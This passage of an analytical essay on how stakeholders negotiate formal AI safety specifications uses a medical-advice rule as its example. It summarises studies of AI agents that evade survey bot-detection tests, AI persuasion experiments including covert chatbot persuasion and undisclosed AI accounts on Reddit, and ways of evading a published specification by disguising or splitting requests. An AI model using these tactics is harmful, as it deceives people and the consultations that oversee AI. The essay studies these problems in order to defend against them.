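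Critical systems heuristics is a checklist that includes the question of who acts as "witness" for people whom a plan affects but does not involve, and who ought to. i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) extends this question to future generations and non-human nature. *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice* (2019) describes using the checklist to gather requirements for Homesound, a system that safeguards elderly people living alone. Using the checklist makes organisers notice when there is no witness, but they still have to decide how much power to give one.

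### Appointing and correcting a proxy

Someone who exists can usually correct a proxy sooner or later. The librarians saw the prototypes and asked for changes. A court can remove a child's guardian, and the child can eventually complain. But *The Politics of Non‐Existence* (Setälä, 2024) points out that people who don't exist can't authorise anyone to speak for them, hold that person to account or dispute what the person says in their name.

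People alive now therefore have to choose the proxy, and they have a reason to prefer someone undemanding. A court or a lottery could make the appointment more independent, but the people represented still couldn't correct a mistake. The same would be true of an AI system acting as their proxy.

Setälä distinguishes two ways that representation of future people can fail. Misrepresentation means getting their interests wrong, through ignorance, bias or opportunism. Negligence means failing to give those interests proper consideration, even when everyone understands them. Discussion among people with varied views is a good remedy for misrepresentation, because participants can expose each other's self-serving claims. It may do less about negligence, since a group can know that a decision will hurt later people and still prefer it.

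The organisers can check some of a proxy's factual claims. Friedman and colleagues describe UrbanSim, software that simulates city growth over twenty years or more. When its developers started it with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, its forecast of where jobs would be in 1994 correlated at 0.92 with their actual locations. A similar test could show whether to trust a model of antibiotic resistance, but not how people in 2080 will weigh a slightly higher risk of infection against other things they want.

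Two proxies for the same people can therefore disagree without either being dishonest. One might demand strict limits on antibiotics to keep them working in 2080. Another might argue that free use now will leave the next generation healthier, richer and better able to develop new drugs. The world model might settle part of this dispute, but nobody can ask the people of 2080 about the rest. If each proxy has a veto, their disagreement blocks the specification, and if the organisers appoint only one, they have largely chosen the answer. Future people will also disagree among themselves. Those with access to a doctor may want a different value of δ from those without, as they do now.

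It is also unclear how much weight a proxy should have. If births continue at the current rate, about 13 billion people will be born in the next century, compared with 8.2 billion alive today. If seats were allocated in proportion to these numbers, proxies chosen by living people would cast about 61% of the votes on behalf of the unborn.

### The Future Design experiments

In a research programme called Future Design, the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues have tested what happens when a participant speaks for later generations.

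In its first experiment, in 2014, 180 students at a Japanese university played a game in groups of three. Each group represented one generation in a chain of five and had up to ten minutes to choose between two options. Option A gave the first group 3,600 yen to share, and option B gave it 2,700. If a group chose A, both options were worth 900 yen less to the next group. If it chose B, the next group faced the same amounts as before. If every group chose B, each would get 2,700 yen, but if every group chose A, the first would get 3,600, the second 2,700, the third 1,800 and so on.

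In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group had to act as a proxy, negotiating on behalf of the groups that would follow. The proxy was still paid from the current group's money, so had no financial reason to do the job well. Groups with a proxy chose the sustainable option B in 21 of 35 cases (60%), compared with 7 of 25 (28%) for groups without one. The other members changed their views too, with 54% ending up in favour of B, compared with 28% of participants in groups without a proxy. But three in ten proxies finished the discussion in favour of A, the option that hurt the groups they represented.

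The difference is large, but the 60 decisions came from only 12 independent chains, because groups could see what earlier groups in their chain had chosen. The experimenters also suspected that Japanese students might have been trying to please the professors who gave the instructions. The proxies had an unusually easy job, because everyone knew exactly what the next group wanted, which was more money.

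Saijo's review *Future design* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where about 30% of groups chose the sustainable option whether or not they had a proxy. The researchers then had all three participants in each group imagine themselves as the next generation and say what they would want the current one to choose. The participants then returned to their own roles and chose again, by majority vote if they disagreed. The share of sustainable choices rose to over 80%. In a field experiment in Nepal, researchers told participants that the reasons for their decisions would be passed on to later generations, and sustainable choices rose from 64% to 85%.

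Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, tried the idea in 2015 while planning for 2060. According to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the organisers formed four groups of five or six residents, and two of the groups spoke as people living in 2060. Their visions were clearly different from the other groups' visions. Saijo describes residents who spoke for the present as worrying about a shortage of nursing homes, while those who spoke for 2060 proposed a nature park on a local mountain that had inspired a famous author. In a later session on the water supply, residents proposed higher charges, which the town introduced. Osaka University reports that the town used the method for its main administrative plan in 2019. Residents accepting a higher bill is better evidence than a choice in a game, although nobody knows whether the town would have raised the charges anyway.

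These results support asking everyone to take the point of view of future generations more than they support appointing a separate negotiator for them. The separate negotiator made no difference in Dhaka, and Saijo reports that discussions often end in deadlock when one group speaks for the present generation and another for future ones, whereas people who take both roles in turn can reconcile the two views in their own minds. This is more encouraging for a panel of a few hundred people who have time to do the exercise than for a negotiation between companies and governments, whose representatives have instructions to follow. Saijo founded the field he is reviewing, and he acknowledges that its long-term effects need more research.

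### Discounting later harm

A group that takes later harm into account has to decide how much weight to give it. Economists commonly divide a future amount by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the annual discount rate and t is the number of years until it occurs. At 3% a year, harm to a million people a century from now counts as much as the same harm to about 52,000 people today (1,000,000/1.03¹⁰⁰). The table shows how much the result depends on the rate.

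| Annual rate | Harm to a million people in 50 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 951,000 | 905,000 | 819,000 |
| 1% | 608,000 | 370,000 | 137,000 |
| 3% | 228,000 | 52,000 | 2,700 |
| 5% | 87,000 | 7,600 | 58 |

With a 3% annual discount rate, the medical-advice rule's limit of 1 case per million today would rise to about 19 per million a century from now.

A rate like 3% usually combines several considerations. A standard formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, is

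r = ρ + ηg

where g is the growth rate of people's consumption, η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and ρ (rho) is a preference for earlier benefits simply because they are earlier. If ρ is 1%, η is 1 and g is 2%, the rate is 3%.

The ηg term is a good reason to discount money, because an extra dollar will do less for people who are much richer, but a poor reason to discount deaths, since a rich person loses no less by dying. The remaining term, ρ, discounts later enjoyments merely because they come later, which Ramsey himself thought indefensible.

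Later harm may also never happen. If each year brings a 1% chance of a new treatment that makes resistant infections harmless, there is a 37% chance that the danger will remain after a century. This is a sound reason to give the harm less weight, but that adjustment belongs in the world model, which already has to represent uncertainty. Discounting the harm again in the safety specification would count the same uncertainty twice.

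Refusing to discount at all is also a problem, because a rule that harmed one extra person a year forever would then outweigh any finite benefit to people alive today. At 3%, the same endless harm counts as about 33 people. Even a rate of 0.1%, which might reflect the yearly chance that humanity dies out, reduces the total to about 1,000. A very low rate is therefore defensible, but there is little reason to apply 3% to serious harm. The parties are unlikely to reach this conclusion by negotiating, because none of them has a selfish reason to object to a high rate.

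The Karlskrona Manifesto rejects the idea that protecting future people must mean sacrifices now. Sometimes no sacrifice is needed, as when good records of how a system behaves help both today's engineers and later ones. But if a patient would recover faster with an antibiotic that a later patient will need more, the parties have to choose between the two patients.

### People whose existence depends on the choice

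In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a difficulty that remains even if future harm counts as much as present harm. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a month later would have had a different child. A worldwide rule about how AIs answer medical questions would affect when people see a doctor, use contraception, travel and meet each other. After several generations, almost nobody alive under one rule would have existed under another.

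Suppose the parties allow unrestricted use of antibiotics, and people in 2150 suffer as a result but still have lives worth living. Under a stricter rule, these particular people would never have been born, so the permissive rule has not made any of them worse off. This makes it hard to say whom the rule has wronged, a difficulty called the non-identity problem.

A stakeholder normally objects to an option because they would do better under a different one. A proxy can't make that objection on behalf of people who would not exist under the alternative. Nash's bargaining solution has the same problem, because it requires a value for what each party gets if the talks fail, and there is no obvious value for a party who would then not exist.

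Parfit replied that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who could have lived instead. This suits a safety specification quite well, because the threshold δ limits a rate of harm, and a verifier can compare rates in two populations with no members in common. The reply is harder to apply when the choice also affects how many people will live. Ranking outcomes by total wellbeing, for example, can put a huge population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

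Other philosophers argue that people can have a complaint without being worse off than they would otherwise have been. If everyone has a right to effective treatment for common infections, a decision that makes such treatment impossible wrongs anyone born without it. Critics answer that someone glad to be alive might willingly give up that complaint. A right to a minimum standard also gives no grounds to object to a choice that leaves everyone just above it when different people could have lived much better.

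People can also owe something to whoever will occupy a position. A builder has a duty to make a school safe for its pupils in 2060 without knowing who they will be. A proxy could likewise speak for "the patients of 2150" without specifying which individuals they are. This matches how people ordinarily think about safety, but it does not identify anyone whom the choice made worse off.

Some philosophers accept that nobody is wronged in such cases. On that view, present parties might still protect later people out of concern, but a proxy could not claim to defend anyone's rights. The first three replies all support some limit on later harm, so the parties could agree to set one without deciding which reply is right. They would still have to choose between reducing total harm and guaranteeing a minimum. The problem does not arise for children already alive, since no rule adopted now can change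 whether they were born.

### Revision as a substitute for presence

People born after an agreement is made can still help to change it. Software engineers already expect change. Becker and colleagues cite the software researcher Lehman, who proposed a law that a program reflecting some external reality must keep changing or become less and less useful. Herrmann and colleagues want stakeholders to be able to redefine and renegotiate their values after a system is in use.

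The parties could provide for this in several ways, which differ in what happens if they later fail to agree:

- With an expiry date, the specification lapses unless the parties renew it. If renewal needs unanimity, one party can end it by refusing.
- With a scheduled review, the specification continues unless the parties change it. If changes need unanimity, anyone who benefits from the old text can keep it.
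- With an amendment rule, a specified majority can change the text at any time. The size of that majority determines how secure the text is.

None of these brings in everyone in time. If reviews take place every five years, a child born just after the first agreement will be about 20 at the fourth review, and others will have settled the first three. A review also can't reverse past harm.

Revising a specification takes more work when it has a proof attached, because the proof covers only one version each of the system, the specification and the world model. If the developer retrains the system, or new evidence changes the world model, somebody has to produce a new proof. Until then, the developer must keep using the old version, run the new one without a guarantee, or switch the system off.

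Only some changes to the specification itself require a new proof. A proof that the added risk is at most 1 per million also proves that it is at most 2 per million, so the parties can relax δ without any new work. If they tighten δ to 0.5 per million, the old proof is not enough, because the true figure could be 0.3 or 0.9. Widening the definition of serious harm, for instance to include kidney damage that develops over two years, also requires a new proof. Strengthening a protection may therefore take more work than weakening it, which gives a developer under commercial pressure a reason to favour the weaker text.

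Repeated reviews add to this risk. If reviews happen every five years and each has an independent 10% chance of removing a protection, the protection has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of surviving every review for a century. Later reviewers might restore it, but some people would have lived without it in the meantime.

Making the text very hard to change is also dangerous, because it can make mistakes permanent. In the mid-twentieth century, many American doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. A permanent specification written then might have required AI systems to do the same. Its authors would have been sincere and well informed by the standards of their time, and negotiation among them might not have revealed the mistake.

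A rule that makes limits easier to tighten than to loosen isn't neutral, even if it looks cautious, because a stricter limit can deny answers to people who have no doctor. It makes more sense to base the difficulty of amending a limit on whether later people could undo the harm. If δ is too high for advice about headaches, reviewers can lower it and the extra harm will stop. But if the answers have made an important antibiotic useless, changing the text won't make the drug work again, so limits on that kind of damage should be much harder to relax.

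The parties should also record why they chose each limit. The Nepal experiment suggests that knowing that people will later read the reasons can itself lead to better decisions. A record would also let reviewers in 2060 tell whether a limit rested on a factual mistake or on a value that they still share.

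## Parties with reasons to mislead or obstruct

A record of why the parties chose a limit helps later reviewers only if it gives their real reasons. WinWin assumes that parties will mostly be honest about their reasons because, as Boehm argues, a deal that makes one party lose usually ends up hurting the apparent winners too. Boehm also expects people to trust others more as those others keep asking about their needs and acting on them.

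### When good faith pays

Boehm defines WinWin as a method for "interdependent" stakeholders, and the argument depends on that condition. Suppose two parties to a project meet every month, and each gains 3 units a month while both are honest. A party that misleads an honest partner gains 5 that month. If the partner notices, the two stop cooperating and each gets only 1 a month from then on. Let w be the probability that there will be another meeting, and q the probability that the partner notices a deception. Honesty pays if

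w ≥ 1/(1 + q)

If the partner always notices deception, a 50% chance of another meeting is enough to deter it. The STARS organisations, which met monthly for half a year, were in that position until near the end. If the partner notices only one deception in five, the chance of another meeting has to be at least 83%, and if the partner notices one in a hundred, it has to be at least 99%.

A worldwide specification has weak protection against misleading answers. Someone who answers a survey about δ may never deal with the organisers again. Companies and governments do deal with each other repeatedly, but few of their partners could tell an added risk of 2 per million from one of 1 per million, so a false figure might go unnoticed for years.

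Other parties would prefer that the talks fail. A developer whose AI system keeps answering medical questions during the talks may lose nothing by delay. Stalling is also hard to distinguish from diligence, because conscientious participants use many of the same tactics. In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime US intelligence agency, wrote a manual that advised saboteurs to haggle over precise wording, refer matters to large committees and reopen decisions from the last meeting. WinWin permits most of this.

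### Rivals who compare gains

A party may also reject an agreement that benefits it because a rival would benefit more. International-relations scholars argued about this in the 1980s and 1990s. Kenneth Waltz had written that insecure states ask who will gain more from cooperation, instead of whether both will gain. Joseph Grieco expressed the idea in 1988 as

U = V − k(W − V)

where U is the value a state places on an agreement, V is what it gains, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. If an agreement gives state A 4 units and state B 6, its value to A is 4 − 2k. With k at 1, A accepts. With k at 3, the value is −2 and A refuses, although it would have gained 4 units.

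B can save the agreement by giving up one unit, because A has no gap to object to if each gets 5. This would be an ordinary WinWin option if the two could measure their gains. With AI, they would have to guess, because nobody knows how much a country gains from being a few months ahead. If both states cared only about the gap, anything that improved A's position would worsen B's equally, and they would have nothing to negotiate.

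Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation less as the number of states grows. When two states out of twelve cooperate, both gain relative to the other ten, and a state that refuses may fall behind those that accept. Robert Powell argued in the same year that states worry about relative gains when a partner could turn them into a military advantage, and much less when using force would bring losses too great to be worthwhile.

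On these arguments, rivalry should do little harm to a rule for medical advice, which gives nobody a military advantage. It is a bigger obstacle to limits on systems that can break into computer networks or speed up weapons research. In those areas the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, look more like Grieco's two states than Snidal's dozen. A proof that both can check would help each confirm that the other's declared system respects a limit, but it would not cover a system that one of them had kept secret.

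### Exaggerating a preference

Even parties who want an agreement can gain by misstating what they want. In the large groups that Mailath and Postlewaite model, for example, people understate the value of a shared benefit so that others will pay for it. How well misreporting works depends on how the organisers combine the reports.

Suppose five parties each report the largest δ they want, and the limit is set at the mean. If they truthfully report 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 per million, the limit is 4. If the last party reports 30 instead, the limit rises to 8, much closer to the 10 it wants. Reporting 40 would get it exactly 10. The others can retaliate by reporting 0. If the organisers allow nothing above 30, the likely outcome is four reports of 0 and one of 30, which gives a limit of 6. That is further from what four of the five parties wanted than the limit truthful reports would have produced.

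The median of the honest reports is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last party reports 30. Exaggeration failed in the same way in the earlier majority vote on δ. If the last party reported less than 3, it could only lower a limit it already thinks is too low. Likewise, if the party that wants 1 misreported, it could only raise the limit. No party therefore gains by lying. This assumes, as in the vote on δ, that each party likes values less the further they are from its ideal, which economists call having single-peaked preferences.

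In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described a family of rules that give parties with single-peaked preferences no reason to lie. Each rule takes the n parties' reported ideals, adds n − 1 fixed values chosen in advance, and picks the median of the whole set. The family includes every such rule that uses only the reported ideals, treats the parties alike, and never picks a value when another would suit everyone better.

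The choice of fixed values determines how cautious the rule is. With five parties, two fixed values at 0 and two very high ones give the ordinary median, 3. Three at 0 and one very high give the second-lowest report, 2, and four at 0 give the lowest, 1. A group worried about serious harm could therefore choose a strict rule without giving any party a reason to exaggerate. Under the strictest rule, though, any party can force δ down to 0, and people who have no doctor would then get no answer. The parties would also have to agree on the fixed values before they knew one another's ideals.

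### Many clauses at once

Moulin's result covers the choice of a single number. For choices in general, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, unless one voter dictates the result. This holds for any rule that picks one winner without using chance, provided that at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order.

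Voters can get a better result by voting against their real preference, as the three versions of the medical-advice rule from the earlier voting example (Separate, Average and Higher) show. Suppose the organisers first put Separate against Higher, and then put the winner against Average. If everyone votes honestly, Separate wins the first round and Average wins the second, which is the worst outcome for people with doctors. If those people vote for Higher in the first round, although they prefer Separate, Higher wins both rounds and they get their second choice.

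The theorem proves that such situations exist, but not how common they are. In a large electorate, one false ballot rarely changes the result, and a voter has to predict how others will vote to know which false ballot would help, so the danger comes mainly from organised blocs with good polling.

A safety specification has many clauses, and the organisers might hope to protect all of them by taking a median on each. That works if what a party wants in one clause does not depend on the others. In a specification it often does. Suppose three parties vote first on whether "serious harm" should have a narrow or a broad definition, and then take the median of their preferred values of δ:

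| Party | Preferred definition | δ it wants under the narrow definition | δ it wants under the broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' group | Broad | 1 | 1 |
| Hospitals | Broad | 1 | 3 |
| Developer | Narrow | 1 | 3 |

The hospitals and the developer want a higher limit under the broad definition because that definition counts more cases. If the patients' group votes honestly, the broad definition wins and the limit δ is 3, but if it votes for the narrow definition, δ is 1. If the group cares more about the limit than the definition, it will vote against the definition it believes in, and later readers of the record would conclude that patients had wanted the narrow one.

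No voting rule protects against false premises, and a party can mislead without lying. *Towards use of i\*, to addressing AI Alignment* (Gross, 2023) retells a Danish planning dispute over the site of a bus terminal. The mayor and the planners correctly argued that the mayor's preferred site would shorten passengers' transfers, but they did not mention that they had laid out the transport system to justify that site. Opponents argued about transfer times, and the town later got the extra accidents, noise and pollution that the opponents had feared.

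An AI developer could do something similar by choosing which medical questions to test, then asking the parties to set δ from the results. Gross proposes that analysts map each party's goals and dependencies in i*, a modelling notation, and ask why each stated constraint holds and what alternatives were possible. Gross concedes that a notation may make little difference when a powerful party is determined to hide what it knows. Access to the developer's unpublished results would probably help more than a notation.

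### Participants who do not exist

EasyWinWin uses anonymity to encourage candour. This is fairly safe because the moderator knows who the ten or so participants are, but in an open consultation one person can pose as thousands.

The median offers little protection against this. If the party that wants a δ of 10 enters four invented participants who also report 10, there are nine reports and the median is 10. In a large survey, if a share s of the responses are fakes that all push δ upwards, the overall median falls a fraction 1/(2(1 − s)) of the way up the ranked genuine responses. With 6% fakes that is the 53rd percentile, which is a small error, but with 41% it is the 85th. If half the responses are fake, the fakes decide the result.

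Mass impersonation in public consultations predates language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, and one college student on the other side submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

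A more recent case involved far fewer messages. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area rejected a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. A Los Angeles Times report syndicated by GovTech traces more than 20,000 of the opposing comments to CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the board's vote was 7–5 and that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) reports that when the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the regulator. Using software to draft messages for people who agree to send them is not fraud, and three denials do not show how many of the comments were sent with the named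 person's agreement.

Floods like these seem to be unusual. *DOCKET* (2026), an analysis of 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, finds that commenters discuss specific provisions and bring specialised knowledge about a third of the time. When agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording in 11–26% of cases. But when language models were asked in the same study how the rules should change, they mostly repeated points made by government and industry commenters. They rarely raised points made by unions, advocacy groups or individuals, even when the prompt assigned them a persona. People who use AI in good faith to help write comments could therefore tilt a consultation towards government and industry views without meaning to.

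Online surveys, which AI developers have relied on most for public input, have a related problem. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, kept its answers consistent with an invented biography, and could follow an instruction to skew a poll. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey is much easier than joining a survey company's panel, building a credible history there and evading its checks for coordinated activity. Their distinction is fair, although one of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

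Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for AI responses on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on the worst platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some of those who failed may have been humans who pasted in text. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports lower figures from a Prolific-funded study: under 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth.

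Averages like these can hide a sudden attack on a single survey. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (Gurr, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian survey that was designed to build consensus over three rounds and expected to draw about 60 responses. It had received 32 after three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had written most of the responses, apparently for a $20 voucher. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that people who send AI agents to answer surveys mostly want a few dollars and have no wish to change the result. The agents' answers are still worthless, because an agent has no experience of managing without a doctor.

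Someone who did want to change the result would be harder to stop. A designer who knew the tests in advance built one of the agents in Zhang and colleagues' study, and the tests never detected it. Each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1, so they reason that nobody would use such an agent to earn money. That reasoning does not apply to a company or government with a stake in δ. At the same price, a thousand false responses would cost about $6,000, plus the cost of opening the accounts.

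Random selection is a good defence because outsiders cannot volunteer for the panel. Checking identities also helps, but the guidance that Gurr and colleagues summarise warns that video checks and requests for personal details can deter genuine participants. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Most of them live in poorer countries, where doctors also tend to be scarce, so a strict identity check would exclude many of the people whom the medical-advice rule affects most.

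### AI systems that argue a case

Artificial advocates can still put pressure on genuine participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, had researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

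The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters held an AI system to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as debaters who had trained against it. Participants were poor judges of accuracy, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought the other side had made things up.

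In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI system by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, however, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

AI persuasion may affect people much less in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard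 deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no sign outside experiments of the effects that laboratory results suggest. This is reassuring for elections but much less so for deliberation, because its participants have agreed to listen to arguments on a set topic and then vote. Their situation is closer to the open conversation. A shift of 21 points would raise support for a higher δ from 45% to 66%.

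The experiments also suggest some protections. The organisers could limit the length and frequency of messages, because such limits removed the AI systems' advantage over trained debaters. They could hold the vote weeks after the discussion, though a delay weakens honest arguments as well as misleading ones. They should also check factual claims themselves, since participants do not reliably notice false ones.

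*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested conversations on 60 British policy issues and found that telling people they were talking to an AI made little difference, while showing them that the chatbot intended to persuade them, along with its actual instructions, reduced its influence on every issue. The rules of a deliberation could require such disclosure, but people with something to hide would ignore them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses one such deception, in which University of Zurich researchers used undisclosed AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds.

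AI advocates could also help weaker parties. People without doctors can't afford champion debaters, but a cheap AI system might argue their case as well as a company's lawyers argue the opposing one. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever builds the most capable systems can decide which positions those systems will argue for. In a negotiation over an AI specification, the developers are parties to the dispute and would also supply every side's advocates.

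### Planning for hostile parties

Software engineers use the term "negative stakeholders" for people who want a system to fail or who want to abuse it. They study these people through misuse cases, which Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl introduced around 2000. A misuse case describes how someone could use a system to do harm, just as an ordinary use case describes how someone uses it to get something done. In an example by the requirements engineer Ian Alexander, a driver wants to drive a car and a thief wants to steal it. The engineers add a lock, but a thief could still short-circuit the ignition, so they also add a device that locks the transmission.

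The sequence resembles bargaining because each side answers the other's move, but the thief takes no part in the negotiation, has no win condition, and can't veto the lock. The engineers imagine the thief's goals and write requirements to block them.

Misuse cases can expose gaps that honest negotiators overlook. For example, someone might ask an AI system about a drug in order to poison a relative. The medical-advice rule ignores harm to third parties, so it would allow an answer that helped the poisoner. People with and without doctors could negotiate over δ for months without noticing this gap, because neither group asks questions with poisoning in mind.

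The method requires somebody to decide who counts as a negative stakeholder, such as a car thief. That is easy for a car, but most parties with a reason to mislead others about AI also have legitimate interests. A developer may play down its system's risks and still know better than anyone which limits it can meet. A government may want to use the same model for surveillance and in its clinics. Organisers who treated such parties purely as threats would lose their knowledge and probably their compliance. Whoever makes that decision could also easily use the label to silence critics.

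A sensible compromise is to negotiate with these parties and also write misuse cases about them. For the developer, the organisers would ask how a company could satisfy the wording of the rule with the least effort, for instance by declining every difficult question, and could then adjust the wording. Doing the same for every party, including themselves, would avoid singling anyone out.

### What a published specification gives away

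The openness that Dalrymple and colleagues value in a written specification also helps people who want to evade it. If it describes requests that the system declines, they know which ones to disguise. If a limit applies to each answer separately, they may try to split one harmful request into parts that are answered separately.

Knowing the tests in advance can help a great deal. Besides the survey agent that escaped detection, Zhang and colleagues tried six that experts had built without seeing the tests, and all six failed. They recommend varying the tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

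Cryptographers traditionally give the opposite advice. Since Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle in 1883, they have designed ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Publishing the design then does little damage and lets friendly experts find mistakes. But a key is short, random and easy to replace. The terms of a safety specification can't serve as the secret, because the parties have to read and accept them.

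The organisers could publish the terms and keep some of the enforcement confidential, much as tax authorities publish the law but not how they choose which returns to audit. For the medical-advice rule, everyone would see δ and the definition of serious harm, but only inspectors would see how the system recognises a disguised request. Terms and enforcement are not always easy to separate. If the confidential checks led the system to turn away many honest questions from people without doctors, those people would lose access to advice because of a rule they had never seen or accepted.

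Publishing a rule can also undermine a proof. A world model might estimate the harm from an answer based on how people have asked so far. Once hostile users know the rule and change how they ask, that estimate is out of date, even if the verifier made no mistake. To withstand this, the proof would have to cover every way people could ask, which is much harder than covering the ways they ask now.

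## Formal specifications that most parties cannot read

Publishing a specification helps only the people who can read it. The clients of the USC library projects could read their system descriptions because the students wrote them for clients, in ordinary language. A safety specification for an AI system has to be precise enough for a verifier to check, so it is written in mathematical logic, which very few of the people it affects can read.

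### What sign-off is for

Sign-off is the parties' last chance to catch a mistake before the developer builds on it. It also settles what they agreed, which the STARS organisations kept reinterpreting between meetings. Signing makes each party responsible for the text, and a client who later wants something different usually has to pay for the change.

A party that cannot read a formal specification can still sign it, but it is relying on someone else's account of the text, such as the developer's summary or an adviser's assurance. If that account is wrong, the verifier will check something different from what the party agreed to. A safety proof covers only what engineers call verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and not validation, which checks that the specification describes what people need.

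People sign documents they don't understand, such as mortgages, and mostly come to no harm. They can hire a lawyer who works for them and whom they can sue for bad advice. A court may also refuse to enforce an outrageous term, whereas a verifier would check a system against that term like any other.

### One rule in two languages

In plain words, the medical-advice rule might read:

> The system may answer a medical question only if answering, instead of declining, adds no more than one case of serious harm per million people who ask.

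Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing safety specifications in a probabilistic logic, or as inequalities between the probabilities of reaching certain states of the world. In that style, the rule becomes:

P_answer(F≤30 harm) − P_decline(F≤30 harm) ≤ 0.000001

where harm = death ∨ admission

- P_answer is a probability that the world model calculates on the assumption that the system answers. P_decline is the same probability if it declines.
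- F means "at some point in the future", and ≤30 limits that future to 30 days.
- harm is a label that the world model attaches to some states of a patient.
- ∨ means "or", so the label applies if the patient has died or gone into hospital.
- 0.000001 is the threshold δ, one in a million.

Whoever wrote the formula had to make choices that the plain version left open, even though the formula looks like a faithful translation. They defined serious harm as death or hospital admission. They also had to choose a period, because the verifier needs an end point for its count. An engineer might pick 30 days simply because hospital statistics often use it.

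The third choice is whose risk to average. To calculate P_answer, the world model has to start from some person, such as a typical person with a doctor or a random person from everyone who asks. The formula does not specify which, so a party could understand every symbol in it and still not know.

Each choice can reverse the result. All four figures below are invented, and the first and last come from the earlier example. The threshold is 1 per million throughout.

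| What counts as serious harm | Period | Whose risk | Added risk per million | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or admission | 30 days | People with doctors | +2 | Barred |
| Death only | 30 days | People with doctors | +0.1 | Allowed |
| Death or admission | 7 days | People with doctors | +0.5 | Allowed |
| Death or admission | 30 days | Everyone who asks | −13 | Allowed |

All four versions fit the plain sentence. People who have doctors might have spent months negotiating δ down to 1 per million, then lost that gain because an engineer typed 7 instead of 30.

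### More exact and less legible

Dalrymple and colleagues rank eight kinds of safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Their scale does not measure readability, so the last column here adds it.

| Level | Kind of specification | What a party could read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition | The judges' verdicts |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | The whole text, but not the AI's interpretation |
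| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of a few limited properties | Short formulas, with training |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks that recognise some of the concepts | The formulas, but not the networks |
| 5 | Formal parts that an AI system writes and people audit | Each part, with training |
| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties | All of it in principle, with training and a lot of time |
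| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | Probably too much for anyone |

The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their models' behaviour are close to Level 2. Anyone who reads English can follow most of them, but their effect depends on how the model interprets the words, and nobody can prove much about that interpretation.

Level 4 formulas can stay short, which makes the level look like a good compromise. The medical-advice formula would be a Level 4 specification if "harm" were the output of a neural network trained on patient records. Parties would find the text easier to read but would know less about what it meant, because nothing in it would show whether the network counts slow kidney damage as harm.

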